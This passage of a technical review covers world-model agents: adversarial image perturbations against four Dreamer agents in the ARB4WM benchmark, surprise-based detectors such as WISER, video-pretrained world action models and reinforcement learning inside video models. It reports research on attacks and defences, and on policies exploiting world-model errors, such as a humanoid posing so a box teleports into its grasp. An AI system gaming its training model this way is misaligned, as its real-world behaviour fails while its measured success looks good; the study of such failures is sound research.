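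In contrast, the novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tested could barely identify failing plans. The results may differ because of how each test chose its actions. Hansen and Wang used recorded sequences, while Tian and colleagues used plans that a search had already optimised against the model. A signal that tracks errors on ordinary rollouts may therefore stop working once a planner has searched extensively for plans that score well under the model, but neither group tested its signals in the other's setting.

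Hansen and Wang avoid part of this problem by using the signals in the opposite way, to seek out errors. Their agent simulates several possible futures, picks the one with the highest predicted error and takes those actions in the real environment. The model then trains on what happened. Fifty real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unseen environment, with results approaching those from human-collected data. Searching for errors ruins a plan, but it can improve the model if the agent can still act in the environment and visit those states safely.

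## Can corrupted or adversarial images mislead a world-model agent?

Glare, dirt or a delayed video feed can spoil a camera image, and an attacker can alter one on purpose. A Dreamer agent is particularly vulnerable because a bad image changes the latent state it remembers, which can affect its actions even after the camera recovers. One possible defence is to measure how poorly each image fits the latent state the agent predicted before receiving it.

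### How a bad frame outlasts itself

A corrupted image $x_t$ first alters the random part of the latent state, $z_t$. The sequence model then uses $z_t$ to compute the next memory, $h_{t+1}$, which affects how the encoder interprets the next image. If $e_t$ is a small error in the latent state, the error after $k$ clean frames is roughly

$$e_{t+k} \approx A_{t+k} \cdots A_{t+2}\,A_{t+1}\,e_t$$

where each matrix $A$ plays the part of the Jacobian in an imagined rollout. The difference is that each update now includes a new image, so every clean frame gives the agent a chance to correct the error.

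Suppose each clean frame halves the error. Three clean frames after a single bad image, an eighth of the error remains. If every image is bad and each adds the same error, the total approaches twice the error from one image. An agent that acts on single frames has no memory to carry the error, but a bad image can still have lasting physical effects, such as making a robot fall over.

### Four Dreamer agents under attack

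An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to harm the model's performance as much as possible. ARB4WM, a benchmark from June 2026, measures the effect of these perturbations on four Dreamer-style agents. All four use an RSSM but learn their representations differently: Dreamer reconstructs the image, R2-Dreamer matches image features, Dreamer-InfoNCE picks out the right image from a batch, and DreamerPro matches cluster centres. The benchmark has 20 tasks, ten from the Control Suite and ten from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a window. The agents train on clean images and see perturbed ones only in testing.

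The benchmark summarises performance over a range of perturbation sizes $\epsilon$ with a normalised area under the curve:

$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\,C}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

$R$ is the return or success rate, and $C$ is its highest possible value, which is 1,000 on the Control Suite and 1 on MetaWorld. An agent with a perfect score at every size gets 1, and one whose score falls linearly from perfect to zero gets 0.5.

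The table compares random changes with perturbations that target the agreement between the latent state and the model's prediction of it.

| Agent | Clean return, Control Suite | Random, Control Suite | Targeted, Control Suite | Random, MetaWorld | Targeted, MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 943 | 0.804 | 0.402 | 0.916 | 0.548 |
| R2-Dreamer | 929 | 0.819 | 0.421 | 0.873 | 0.651 |
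| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 903 | 0.763 | 0.382 | 0.930 | 0.656 |
| DreamerPro | 859 | 0.597 | 0.301 | 0.626 | 0.389 |

On the Control Suite, each agent scores roughly half as much under targeted changes as under random ones, so general sensitivity to noise can't explain the gap.

R2-Dreamer has the highest average on both benchmarks, 0.452 on the Control Suite and 0.612 on MetaWorld, compared with 0.406 and 0.590 for Dreamer-InfoNCE. DreamerPro has the lowest on both. These averages count random changes as a sixth kind of attack, which makes every agent look more robust. On the five targeted kinds alone, R2-Dreamer averages 0.379 on the Control Suite and 0.560 on MetaWorld.

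No training objective was the most robust in every test. Dreamer-InfoNCE leads in both MetaWorld columns of the table and R2-Dreamer leads in both Control Suite columns, but Dreamer did slightly better than R2-Dreamer when only some frames were perturbed. Each result comes from 20 repeated evaluations, which do not measure how much scores would vary between separately trained agents.

DreamerPro's weakness is more consistent. Its lower clean score explains only part of this weakness, because it also keeps a smaller share of its clean return than Dreamer in the targeted Control Suite test (35% versus 43%). Yet DreamerPro performed far better than DreamerV3 with Burchi and Timofte's driving-video backgrounds. An objective that helps an agent ignore a moving background may therefore not protect it from small, deliberate changes to the image.

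### Which parts of the agent are vulnerable?

ARB4WM uses perturbations with five targets. The table shows R2-Dreamer's scores for each target, and how often, across the 80 combinations of agent and task, each target led to the lowest score.

| Target of the perturbation | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | Most harmful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's choice of actions | 0.351 | 0.587 | 12 of 80 |
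| The policy's certainty | 0.381 | 0.468 | 28 of 80 |
| The critic's estimate | 0.350 | 0.497 | 32 of 80 |
| The latent state | 0.391 | 0.597 | 4 of 80 |
| Agreement between latent state and prediction | 0.421 | 0.651 | 4 of 80 |

Targeting the critic did as much harm as targeting the policy directly. Targeting the latent state or its predictions was seldom the most harmful, but it still lowered R2-Dreamer's scores far below the 0.819 and 0.873 it kept under random changes. A test that covered only the policy's choice of actions would have missed the most harmful perturbation in 68 of the 80 combinations.

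A trained Dreamer agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate must do its damage through the latent state, which the actor and critic share. The perturbation may make the latent state resemble one in which the robot is failing, so that the actor responds to a failure that has not happened. The finding therefore concerns the shared representation more than any separate fault in the critic.

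Perturbations chosen against one agent also harmed the others. On an easy reaching task, perturbations chosen against Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other three agents with an nAUC of about 0.24, while those chosen against Dreamer left the other three with about 0.45. Keeping a model's weights secret would therefore give only partial protection, at least on this task. ARB4WM tests only agents with world models, so its results do not show whether Dreamer agents are more vulnerable than model-free ones.

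### Early and occasional perturbations

A second set of tests, on four Control Suite tasks, perturbed only some of the frames. The table gives averages over the five targets. These averages are not comparable with the earlier scores, because the second set uses fewer tasks and a smaller range of perturbation sizes.

| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | R2-Dreamer, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
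| All | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Perturbing the first half of an episode did more harm than perturbing the second, although the number of bad frames was the same. The benchmark's developers attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. Another possible explanation is that an agent misled from the start may not have got its robot upright by the time the images clear, and must then do so before it can earn much reward. When the perturbations come later, the robot is already balanced. Clearing the memory when the perturbations stop would help to separate the two effects.

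Agents can recover quickly from occasional perturbations. When the share of bad frames fell from a half to a quarter, the gap between targeted and random changes shrank from 0.18 to 0.02 for R2-Dreamer, far more than a proportional drop. Three clean frames in a row seem to be enough to correct most of the error on these tasks, but one is not.

### Filtering the images

Cleaning each image before it reaches the agent is a simple defence. ARB4WM measures how much of the lost performance a filter restores:

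$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{filtered}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 300 and a filter brings it back to 450, the recovery is 0.25. A negative value means that the filter lowered the return further.

JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker chose perturbations without accounting for these defences. Much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker anticipated them. Adding random noise to the image helped little in either case and sometimes made performance worse.

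Filters also remove detail that the agent needs. Of the eight tasks in this comparison, they helped most when a robot arm slid a plate, which remains recognisable in a blurred image. They helped least when the agent balanced a pole on a cart, where a slight blur can hide the thin pole's angle.

Fang and colleagues did not test their Jacobian penalty, which helped against random noise, on perturbations chosen against the model.

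### Measuring surprise

A detector tries to identify bad images so that the agent can respond to them. DreamerV3 already computes a suitable signal during training, the KL divergence between the inferred and predicted latent states that appears in its loss:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

If the dynamics predictor assigns 99% probability to one of two codes and the encoder, given the image, assigns 99% to the other, the surprise is about 4.5 nats.

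To decide whether surprise is high, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares it with a bound that the world model computes with its memory reset to its starting value. In a familiar environment, the model's memory of what came before should make the next latent state easier to predict. If it doesn't, the method flags the image as new. Early in training the method flags everything, but surprise falls as the model learns how its environment behaves.

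### Choosing among several sensors

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use surprise to decide what the agent should ignore. Their method, WISER, has one version for agents with several sensors and another for agents with a single camera.

With several sensors, WISER searches for the subset whose combined reading best matches the model's prediction. It ranks the sensors by how surprising each one is alone, then switches them off one at a time, starting with the most surprising. For seven sensors, this takes about 14 passes through the model, compared with 127 to check every subset, and gave similar results. The agent trains with random sensors switched off, because a missing sensor would otherwise be surprising in itself.

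The tests used DreamerV3 in two simulators. In the driving simulator CARLA, the car had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road, using inputs that included a camera, a laser scanner and several overhead maps. In Safety Gymnasium, simple robots with three overlapping cameras had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The faults included random pixel noise, glare that whitens the image, jumps in brightness and contrast, blocked regions and delayed frames.

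WISER generally kept the highest scores as sensors failed. In CARLA it matched an agent trained on images with random noise, even when the fault was that same noise. It also beat an agent that had trained with missing sensors but could not choose which ones to switch off, so the ability to choose seems to matter. Delayed frames lowered all the agents' scores. They are probably hard to detect because each is a normal image from a moment earlier.

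At least one sensor always worked in these tests, so they were easier than cases where a fog bank or a power fault affects every sensor at once.

Selecting the least surprising subset of sensors could discard the one reading that matters, because a camera that shows a pedestrian stepping into the road may cause a lot of surprise, while a sensor that reveals nothing new causes none. WISER can keep certain sensors permanently switched on, but someone has to choose them in advance.

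### Rejecting images from a single camera

An agent with one camera has no other input to use, so WISER replaces a rejected image with the model's own prediction. It uses reconstruction error, instead of the divergence above, to decide which images to reject. The model encodes the image, reconstructs it with the memory reset, and measures the average difference per pixel. A decoder trained on normal road scenes reconstructs them well but strange scenes badly. WISER rejects an image if its error is at least five standard deviations above the average for normal scenes.

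The agent passes each accepted image through the decoder, which removes light noise, before using it. After rejecting an image, the agent relies on the dynamics predictor for the latent state, as in an imagined rollout, until it accepts another image. It then realigns its memory with that image.

On the four-lane road, Zollicoffer and colleagues varied the kind of noise, its strength and the share of bad frames. WISER scored highest for all five kinds of noise, ahead of plain DreamerV3, a median filter and the bisimulation method HRSSM. For every method, increasing the share of bad frames did more harm than increasing the noise strength. This agrees with ARB4WM's results for occasional perturbations.

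They also tried two other ways to decide which images to reject. One used the divergence between the predicted and inferred latent states. The other was an image classifier trained on 200,000 images to recognise random pixel noise. The table shows average driving scores, most with a spread of several hundred points.

| Kind of noise | Divergence, 75% of frames bad | Classifier, 75% bad | Divergence, 87.5% bad | Classifier, 87.5% bad |
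|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 242 | 572 | 164 | 391 |
| Shifted colour channels | 106 | −188 | −18 | −439 |
| Brightness and contrast jumps | 72 | −466 | 39 | −1,237 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 | 55 | −717 |
| Blocked regions | 276 | 484 | 258 | 229 |

The classifier did best on the noise it had trained on and failed badly on three of the other kinds. The divergence had modest scores, but none were very low. This is the main argument for using surprise as a signal, since nobody has to list the possible faults beforehand.

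WISER also improved the output of Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large video generator. When 75% of the input video was corrupted, WISER raised a combined measure of video quality from 0.755 to 0.810. The test measured only how good the generated video looked, so it doesn't show whether a robot could act on it.

After rejecting an image, the car drives on predictions. Its estimate of the scene drifts from the real one during that time, and it cannot see a pedestrian who appears. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that the agent could do something cautious in this mode, such as pull over. The reconstruction test needs a decoder, so agents without one, such as R2-Dreamer and MuDreamer, would have to rely on the divergence.

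### When surprise is the wrong signal

Surprise also rises when the image is accurate but the world has changed. A walking robot that steps onto ice receives clean images of movements its model did not predict. If it rejected those images, it would keep acting on predictions for dry ground. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which uses a world model to detect faults in a robot, acknowledges the related problem that a harmless change of terrain may set off a false alarm.

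Harmless but lasting changes are a particular problem for WISER's single-camera version. If a repainted road raises the reconstruction error above the threshold, the agent rejects every image from then on.

Prediction error can also prompt an agent to learn. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses DreamerV3's prediction error to detect unfamiliar conditions so that robots can keep adapting after deployment. LeMémoire stores its prediction errors for a similar purpose. The right response depends on the cause of the error, which cannot be determined from its size. Several sensors may help, because a broken camera's readings usually conflict with those of the other sensors, while a change in the world should affect many of them.

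Zollicoffer and colleagues explored this briefly in the game Crafter, where their agent received six views of the same scene, including a colour image and a map of dangers. Switching off the most surprising views one by one appeared to help when all the grass turned yellow. Relying on a single view tended to work better when cows began to attack or enemies disappeared from the danger map. They regard these results as preliminary.

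An image can also be harmful without causing surprise. *BadWAM* shows that a perturbation can make a world action model, which predicts future frames and actions together, act wrongly while its predicted future stays close to normal. ARB4WM suggests that something similar can happen in Dreamer agents. Perturbations that directly raise surprise, by targeting the agreement between latent state and prediction, were the most harmful in only four of 80 cases. The more harmful ones may raise surprise too, but WISER's tests used only ordinary faults, so its value against deliberate perturbations is unknown.

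Detectors also need different metrics from policies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting false alarms per hour of operation and the delay between the start of a problem and the first useful alert. At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly rejects one frame in 1,000 would raise 72 false alarms an hour. The survey adds that most studies test a single version of a system. If the world model trains further, its normal level of surprise changes, and a threshold set for the old version may no longer fit.

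### What worst-case tests reveal about ordinary changes

A worst-case test shows that a harmful change exists within a given size limit, but not how often such a change would occur by accident. For example, R2-Dreamer scored 0.819 on the Control Suite under random changes, but between 0.350 and 0.421 under targeted ones. Its true worst-case score may be even lower, because a search for harmful changes can miss the most harmful one.

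If an agent were proved safe against every change up to the size limit, the proof would also cover ordinary noise that small, but not a new table texture or a video behind the robot, which changes many pixels by much more. DreamerPro's results suggest that, in practice, an agent can have one of these kinds of robustness without the other.

Worst-case results are most relevant when an attacker or the agent's own planner searches for the model's errors. In tests by Tian and colleagues, planners exploited such errors even when the camera images were clean.

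## Does pretraining on large video datasets make world models generalise better?

Most of the agents covered so far learned from one task or game, so even a new table texture could impair their performance. A model pretrained on large, varied video data should encounter fewer unfamiliar scenes. Experiments from 2026 only partly support this. Pretraining often helps, but robots built on large video generators can still fail when a familiar scene changes colour. What the model learns to predict also seems to matter as much as the amount of video.

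### How a world action model works

Most of the evidence comes from world action models (WAMs), robot policies built on a pretrained image or video generator. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts them with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model of images and text. Both learn to output actions, but WAMs also learn to predict future frames. The VLAs π0 and its successor π0.5 are common baselines.

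*ST-WAM* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. The policy receives the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. A frozen autoencoder compresses the images into latents. A 5-billion-parameter transformer taken from the video generator Wan2.2 learns to predict the latents of future frames, and a smaller transformer learns to predict the next 32 actions.

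Both transformers learn by flow matching, which resembles Dreamer 4's training on noisy frames. Each receives a mixture of the correct answer $x$ (future latents or actions) and random noise $\epsilon$, but predicts the difference $\epsilon - x$ instead of $x$. At test time, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in ten small steps. The robot carries out the first ten actions, and then the model predicts again.

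Some WAMs generate future frames and derive actions from them. Fast-WAM, the baseline in many of these studies, learns to predict frames during training but doesn't generate them at test time, which saves computation. Learning to predict frames can therefore help Fast-WAM only by improving the representation that its action network uses.

Most WAMs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without any reward. ST-WAM predicts frames from the current image and the instruction, but not from a proposed action. It therefore predicts what a demonstrator would probably do next, and cannot compare the consequences of different actions as a planner's dynamics model can. Its results are evidence about visual representations more than about reinforcement learning.

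### Predictions that revert to the training scenes

Wang and colleagues examined the futures predicted by two WAMs, LingBot-VA and a version of Fast-WAM that generates video. Both models were trained on ordinary LIBERO scenes, then tested on images from LIBERO-Plus with a new background, lighting or camera position. The researchers inspected 180 random cases, 30 for each model and type of change. In 70.6% of them, the predicted video clearly drifted back towards the look of ordinary LIBERO.

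Both models started from generators pretrained on a wide range of video, but their predictions still did not stay faithful to an altered scene. Jones and colleagues found something similar in DreamerV3, where fine-tuning the whole pretrained encoder removed most of its robustness to new scenes.

The audit does not establish that the drifting predictions cause the robot to fail. The standard Fast-WAM generates no frames at test time, yet its success rate fell from 97.6% on LIBERO to 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus. A more likely explanation is that the drift and the failures both come from the representation used to produce the frames and the actions.

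To test the representation, the researchers collected 290 sets of three frames. Two frames showed the same arrangement of robot and objects with a different appearance, and the third came from the end of the task. Features from the pretrained encoder DINOv3 placed the altered frame closer to the frame with the same arrangement in 95.2% of the sets. The video generator's latents did so in only 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

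### Adding semantic features

ST-WAM therefore learns to predict future DINOv3 features in addition to the generator's latents. It also uses the current image and instruction to retrieve relevant DINOv3 features from four recent frames. Like Fast-WAM, it skips future prediction at test time.

Wang and colleagues trained each policy for a real robot arm on 50 demonstrations per task in a fixed scene. The five tasks included scooping beans and hanging up a mug. They then tested the policies after changing the tabletop, the lighting, the objects' appearance, or all three, with 30 trials per task and condition.

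| Policy | Training scene | Changed scenes | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 47.3% | 32.8% | 69% |
| Fast-WAM | 64.7% | 25.8% | 40% |
| ST-WAM without future DINOv3 features | 72.0% | 41.0% | 57% |
| ST-WAM without the history lookup | 75.3% | 43.7% | 58% |
| ST-WAM | 79.3% | 61.5% | 78% |

The increase from 25.8% to 61.5% comes from the two additions together, and removing either one loses about half of the gain. Fast-WAM did better than π0 in the training scene but worse in the changed scenes, so predicting video does not automatically make a policy more robust than a VLA.

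Semantic features could not replace the video latents. On LIBERO-Plus, a version that predicted only DINOv3 features succeeded in 39.7% of trials, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM and 66.4% for a version that predicted both. The video latents seem to supply fine detail about positions and movement that the semantic features lack. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports that, in VLAs that also predict future images, semantic targets transferred best to unfamiliar conditions, but even image latents were better than training on actions alone.

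### Testing the effect of robot pretraining

*CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) extends Fast-WAM with features from V-JEPA 2.1, a semantic encoder pretrained on video instead of still images. The encoder processes eight recent frames together, so its features can describe motion as well as objects.

Their most informative test uses RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks. The researchers trained each policy on 2,500 demonstrations in clean scenes, then tested it in scenes with randomised appearance. They did this with and without first pretraining the policy on 5,000 hours of robot data. The table shows success rates over 100 trials per task.

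| Policy | Robot pretraining | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 63.7% | 1.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 5,000 hours | 76.7% | 10.2% |
| CSWAM | None | 78.5% | 9.4% |
| CSWAM | 5,000 hours | 84.5% | 45.2% |

Without robot pretraining, Fast-WAM almost never succeeds in the randomised scenes, even though it starts from a large video generator. Adding 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes to its training raises its success rate there to 91.8%. Pretraining on general video was therefore a poor substitute for varied demonstrations of the tasks.

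Robot pretraining added 35.8 percentage points for CSWAM but only 8.3 for Fast-WAM, so the semantic features and the robot data seem to reinforce each other. The comparison keeps the architecture and task data the same, but the pretrained policies also received more training.

Liu and colleagues also tested both pretrained policies on a real robot that sorted toys and folded towels. Across 120 trials per policy, Fast-WAM succeeded in 27.5% and CSWAM in 70.0%. When the surroundings, lighting, tabletop, objects and containers were all new, CSWAM still sorted toys in 15 of 20 trials but folded the towel in only 2 of 20.

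### Which pretrained generator?

Chun and colleagues, who test only the four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared nine generators. The table gives average success rates.

| Generator | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Image | 3.9 billion | 89.0% |
| OmniGen2 | Image | 4.0 billion | 77.3% |
| Kiwi-Edit | Video editing | 5.0 billion | 77.1% |
| MAGI-1 | Video | 4.5 billion | 76.2% |
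| SANA-Video 2.0 | Video | 4.5 billion | 75.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | Image | 1.1 billion | 72.9% |
| FlashMotion | Video | 5.0 billion | 64.0% |
| FLUX.2, trained from scratch | Image | 3.9 billion | 63.9% |
| Wan2.2 (Fast-WAM) | Video | 5.0 billion | 46.5% |

Pretraining raised FLUX.2's score by 25 points compared with training the same network from scratch. Yet even the version trained from scratch did better than the pretrained Wan2.2, so the network's design matters too. The smallest model also beat three larger ones, so size does not explain the ranking.

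Kiwi-Edit and FlashMotion are adapted versions of Wan2.2. Kiwi-Edit was trained to edit videos from instructions, and it scores 31 points higher than Wan2.2. This may be because editing teaches a model to change the look of a scene while keeping its contents. But the three policies also differ in other ways, and the researchers describe their results as observational.

They also proposed a way to predict robustness before training the policy. They passed 40 ordinary LIBERO images through each generator and found the directions in which its features varied. Let $P$ be the projection onto those directions, and let $d$ be how far the features move when only the appearance changes. Their score is

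$$q = 1 - \frac{\|P d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means the new appearance moves the features entirely in new directions, while a score of 0 means it moves them only in directions that already distinguish ordinary scenes. At 0, the policy may therefore confuse a new colour with a new arrangement of objects.

Zelezetsky and colleagues measured something close to this in encoders trained on one appearance. Across the nine generators, the average score correlates with the success rate at 0.91, or 0.80 without Wan2.2. The correlation is weaker for individual changes. Under new lighting, for example, FLUX.2 trained from scratch has an above-average score but the lowest success rate.

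### FLEX-π and the highest scores

WAMs can also predict geometry. *FLEX-π* (Yan, Liu et al., 2026) trains a WAM with 6 billion parameters to predict future frames, DINOv3 features and pointmaps, which give the 3D position of each pixel. Another network estimates the pointmaps from ordinary images, so the robot needs no depth camera. The WAM starts from Wan2.2 and is pretrained on about 500 hours of robot data.

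On three real tasks with unfamiliar objects and heavy clutter, FLEX-π's average task completion score, which unlike a success rate gives partial credit, fell by 4.7 points. The score of ManiFlow, the strongest baseline in the original scenes, fell by 26.7 points. ManiFlow is a policy with 3D input rather than a WAM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of video pretraining. Fast-WAM's score also fell little, but only because it was already close to zero in the original scenes.

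FLEX-π lost only 4.1 points when it generated actions alone during the test, so its result depends little on generating the future as well. But in a simulated test with few demonstrations, generating video as well as actions raised the same model's success rate from 40.2% to 60.4%.

The next table compares overall success across the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. The score for Cosmos Policy, another WAM, comes from *CogACT2* (2026), a paper on a VLA. Qwen-RobotManip is also a VLA.

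| Policy | Parameters | Robot pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 6 billion | None | 51.5% |
| ST-WAM | 7 billion, plus frozen encoders | None | 72.8% |
| CSWAM | – | Unclear* | 77.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 2 billion | None | 82.2% |
| π0.5 | 3.4 billion | Yes | 84.4–85.7% |
| FLEX-π | 6 billion | 500 hours | 88.6% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | – | 38,100 hours | 89.0% |

\* The text of the paper describes robot pretraining for this test, but its table lists none.

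WAMs without robot pretraining range from 51.5% to 82.2%, so whether they are more robust than VLAs depends on which models are compared. Small differences in this table also mean little, because the robot's instructions in the benchmark's released code included information about the change. Yan and colleagues corrected this for FLEX-π, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, but took the other scores in their comparison from earlier papers.

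Robot pretraining clearly helped Qwen-RobotManip, which scored only 78.3% without it. Models with high average scores can still have weaknesses. *ΔWAM*, for example, does not solve the problems caused by changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

### New tasks

A new task is a harder test than a new appearance because the robot needs movements that its demonstrations did not contain. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, separated video prediction from action selection. A video model generated future frames for an unfamiliar task, and an action decoder inferred the movement between each pair of frames. The decoder had trained on 9,637 hours of robot data and stayed frozen.

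When given real recordings of the unfamiliar tasks, the decoder recovered actions that succeeded in 57.0% of LIBERO trials. With generated videos from Cosmos and Wan2.2, success fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. Even with 50 attempts per problem, at least one attempt succeeded on only about 5% of problems. Using a separate decoder did not make the unfamiliar tasks solvable, but the comparison with real recordings showed that the fault lay in the generated videos.

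The videos looked plausible overall, but the gripper often appeared flat or had impossible fingers. The models had used much of their capacity on the background. Dreamer's reconstruction loss similarly gives little weight to small but important objects.

The remedy was to train the video model through the frozen decoder. Let $f(o_t, o)$ be the decoder's output for the current image and a future image, $\hat{o}$ the generated future, $o$ the recorded one and $v^\star$ the target for the correct action. The extra loss is

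$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VITA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(o_t,\hat{o}) - f(o_t,o)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|f(o_t,\hat{o}) - v^\star\|^2$$

A misplaced finger changes the decoder's output and so increases the loss, while an error on the wall hardly affects it.

| Source of the future images | LIBERO, new tasks | RoboTwin, new tasks in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| Wan2.2 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
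| Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Wan2.2 with the extra loss | 47.0% | 40.4% |
| Cosmos with the extra loss | 51.7% | 36.4% |

These gains are very large, but the same decoder supplied the training signal and was used in the test, so the video models may partly have learned to produce images that suit it. LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM avoid this problem because they choose actions with their own networks. The extra loss helped them less, raising success on LIBERO-Plus from 35.1% to 47.2% for LingBot-VA and from 51.5% to 55.9% for Fast-WAM.

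Zhao and colleagues varied how much data the decoder was pretrained on. With a poorly trained decoder, LingBot-VA did worse than with no extra loss. The loss began to help only once the decoder had trained on somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of data.

A good world model also cannot compensate for a policy that never proposes a useful action. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposed eight options and a world model chose among them. This raised the success rate from 65% to 77% on 16 trained tasks and from 25% to 49% on variants with familiar types of object. On tasks with new objects or motions, the success rate stayed near zero.

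Pretraining on more video may help world models with new tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) tests a 5-billion-parameter WAM on real manipulation tasks absent from its training data. With 300 hours of data from the target robot, the model succeeded in 36.1% of trials. Adding data from other robots, for a total of 6,000 hours, raised this to 46.1%. Adding pretraining on video, much of it recorded by people from a first-person view, raised it to 66.9% with 60,000 hours and 77.8% with 120,000.

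This is the strongest evidence here that large video datasets improve generalisation. The early steps change the type of data as well as the amount. The last step better isolates the effect of the amount, though some of its gain could come from longer training if the larger dataset also meant more updates.

### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

All of these policies learned from demonstrations. A video model that accepts actions as input can also serve as an environment for reinforcement learning, as Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft does. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm, using a 600-million-parameter world model trained on recordings from many robots. The policy was a version of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA that had already learned from demonstrations.

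Training starts from one image and an instruction. The policy chooses actions and the video model generates the resulting frames, for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, then judges whether the robot completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The method runs eight rollouts from the same start and compares their rewards:

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

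Here $r_k$ is the reward of rollout $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two rollouts succeed, each receives an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54. The update makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much each update can change the policy. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rollouts provide no learning signal, so the policy must already succeed occasionally.

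The researchers tested four tasks on a real robot, with 50 trials each. They compared the result with the original policy, with further imitation of successful imagined rollouts, and with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator. The table gives success rates and standard errors.

| Task | Original policy | Further imitation | Trained in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
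| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

Average success rose from 28.5% to 67.5%. The World-Gymnast policy had not trained on these four tasks, whereas the SIMPLER policy had trained in digital copies of them. This is good evidence that training in a video model can improve a real robot's performance, although the improvement came almost entirely from three tasks.

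Sharma and colleagues also edited extra objects into the starting images. Training the policy on these images raised its success from 74% to 78%, but they measured this inside the video model, where a policy can benefit from the model's mistakes. In another test, training the policy from a single image of the real drawer brought its success at closing the drawer to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell.

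In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success over four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for π0.5. *WAM-RL* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a WAM in simulation. Success rose from 68% to 82% on a set of LIBERO tasks but only from 19% to 22% on watering plants.

### Did the model's errors limit the gains?

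Several groups observed model exploitation, in which a policy learns from events that happen in the world model but are impossible in reality. *WoVR* (2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the video model but fails on the real robot. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose because this made a box teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the model's training data, and removed the errors that the policy had exploited.

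*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that policies could improve despite unrealistic frames, as long as these frames did not dominate the updates relevant to real behaviour. Training for too long still made the policies worse in the real world, because they adapted to the world model. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by penalising the parts of a rollout that look most unreliable.

World-Gymnast works only from starting images reasonably close to the video model's training data, and its rewards from GPT-4o can be wrong. When Sharma and colleagues added about 100 real trajectories per task to the video model's data and continued training, success at closing the drawer rose to 95%. Errors in the video model therefore seem to have limited performance, although the policy also received more training. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) calls reinforcement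 learning entirely inside a learned model a critical open problem.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measured how much model errors hurt performance in a simpler setting. On seven tasks, using the learned model to choose among the VLA's proposals gave 82% of the improvement gained by using the simulator itself. With only eight proposals to choose from, there are few chances to exploit an error, so model errors could hurt performance much more in reinforcement learning.

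### Does scale itself help?

The models in these comparisons usually differ in size, data and design at once. A few studies isolate one of these factors, but they mostly measure prediction error instead of success in altered scenes.

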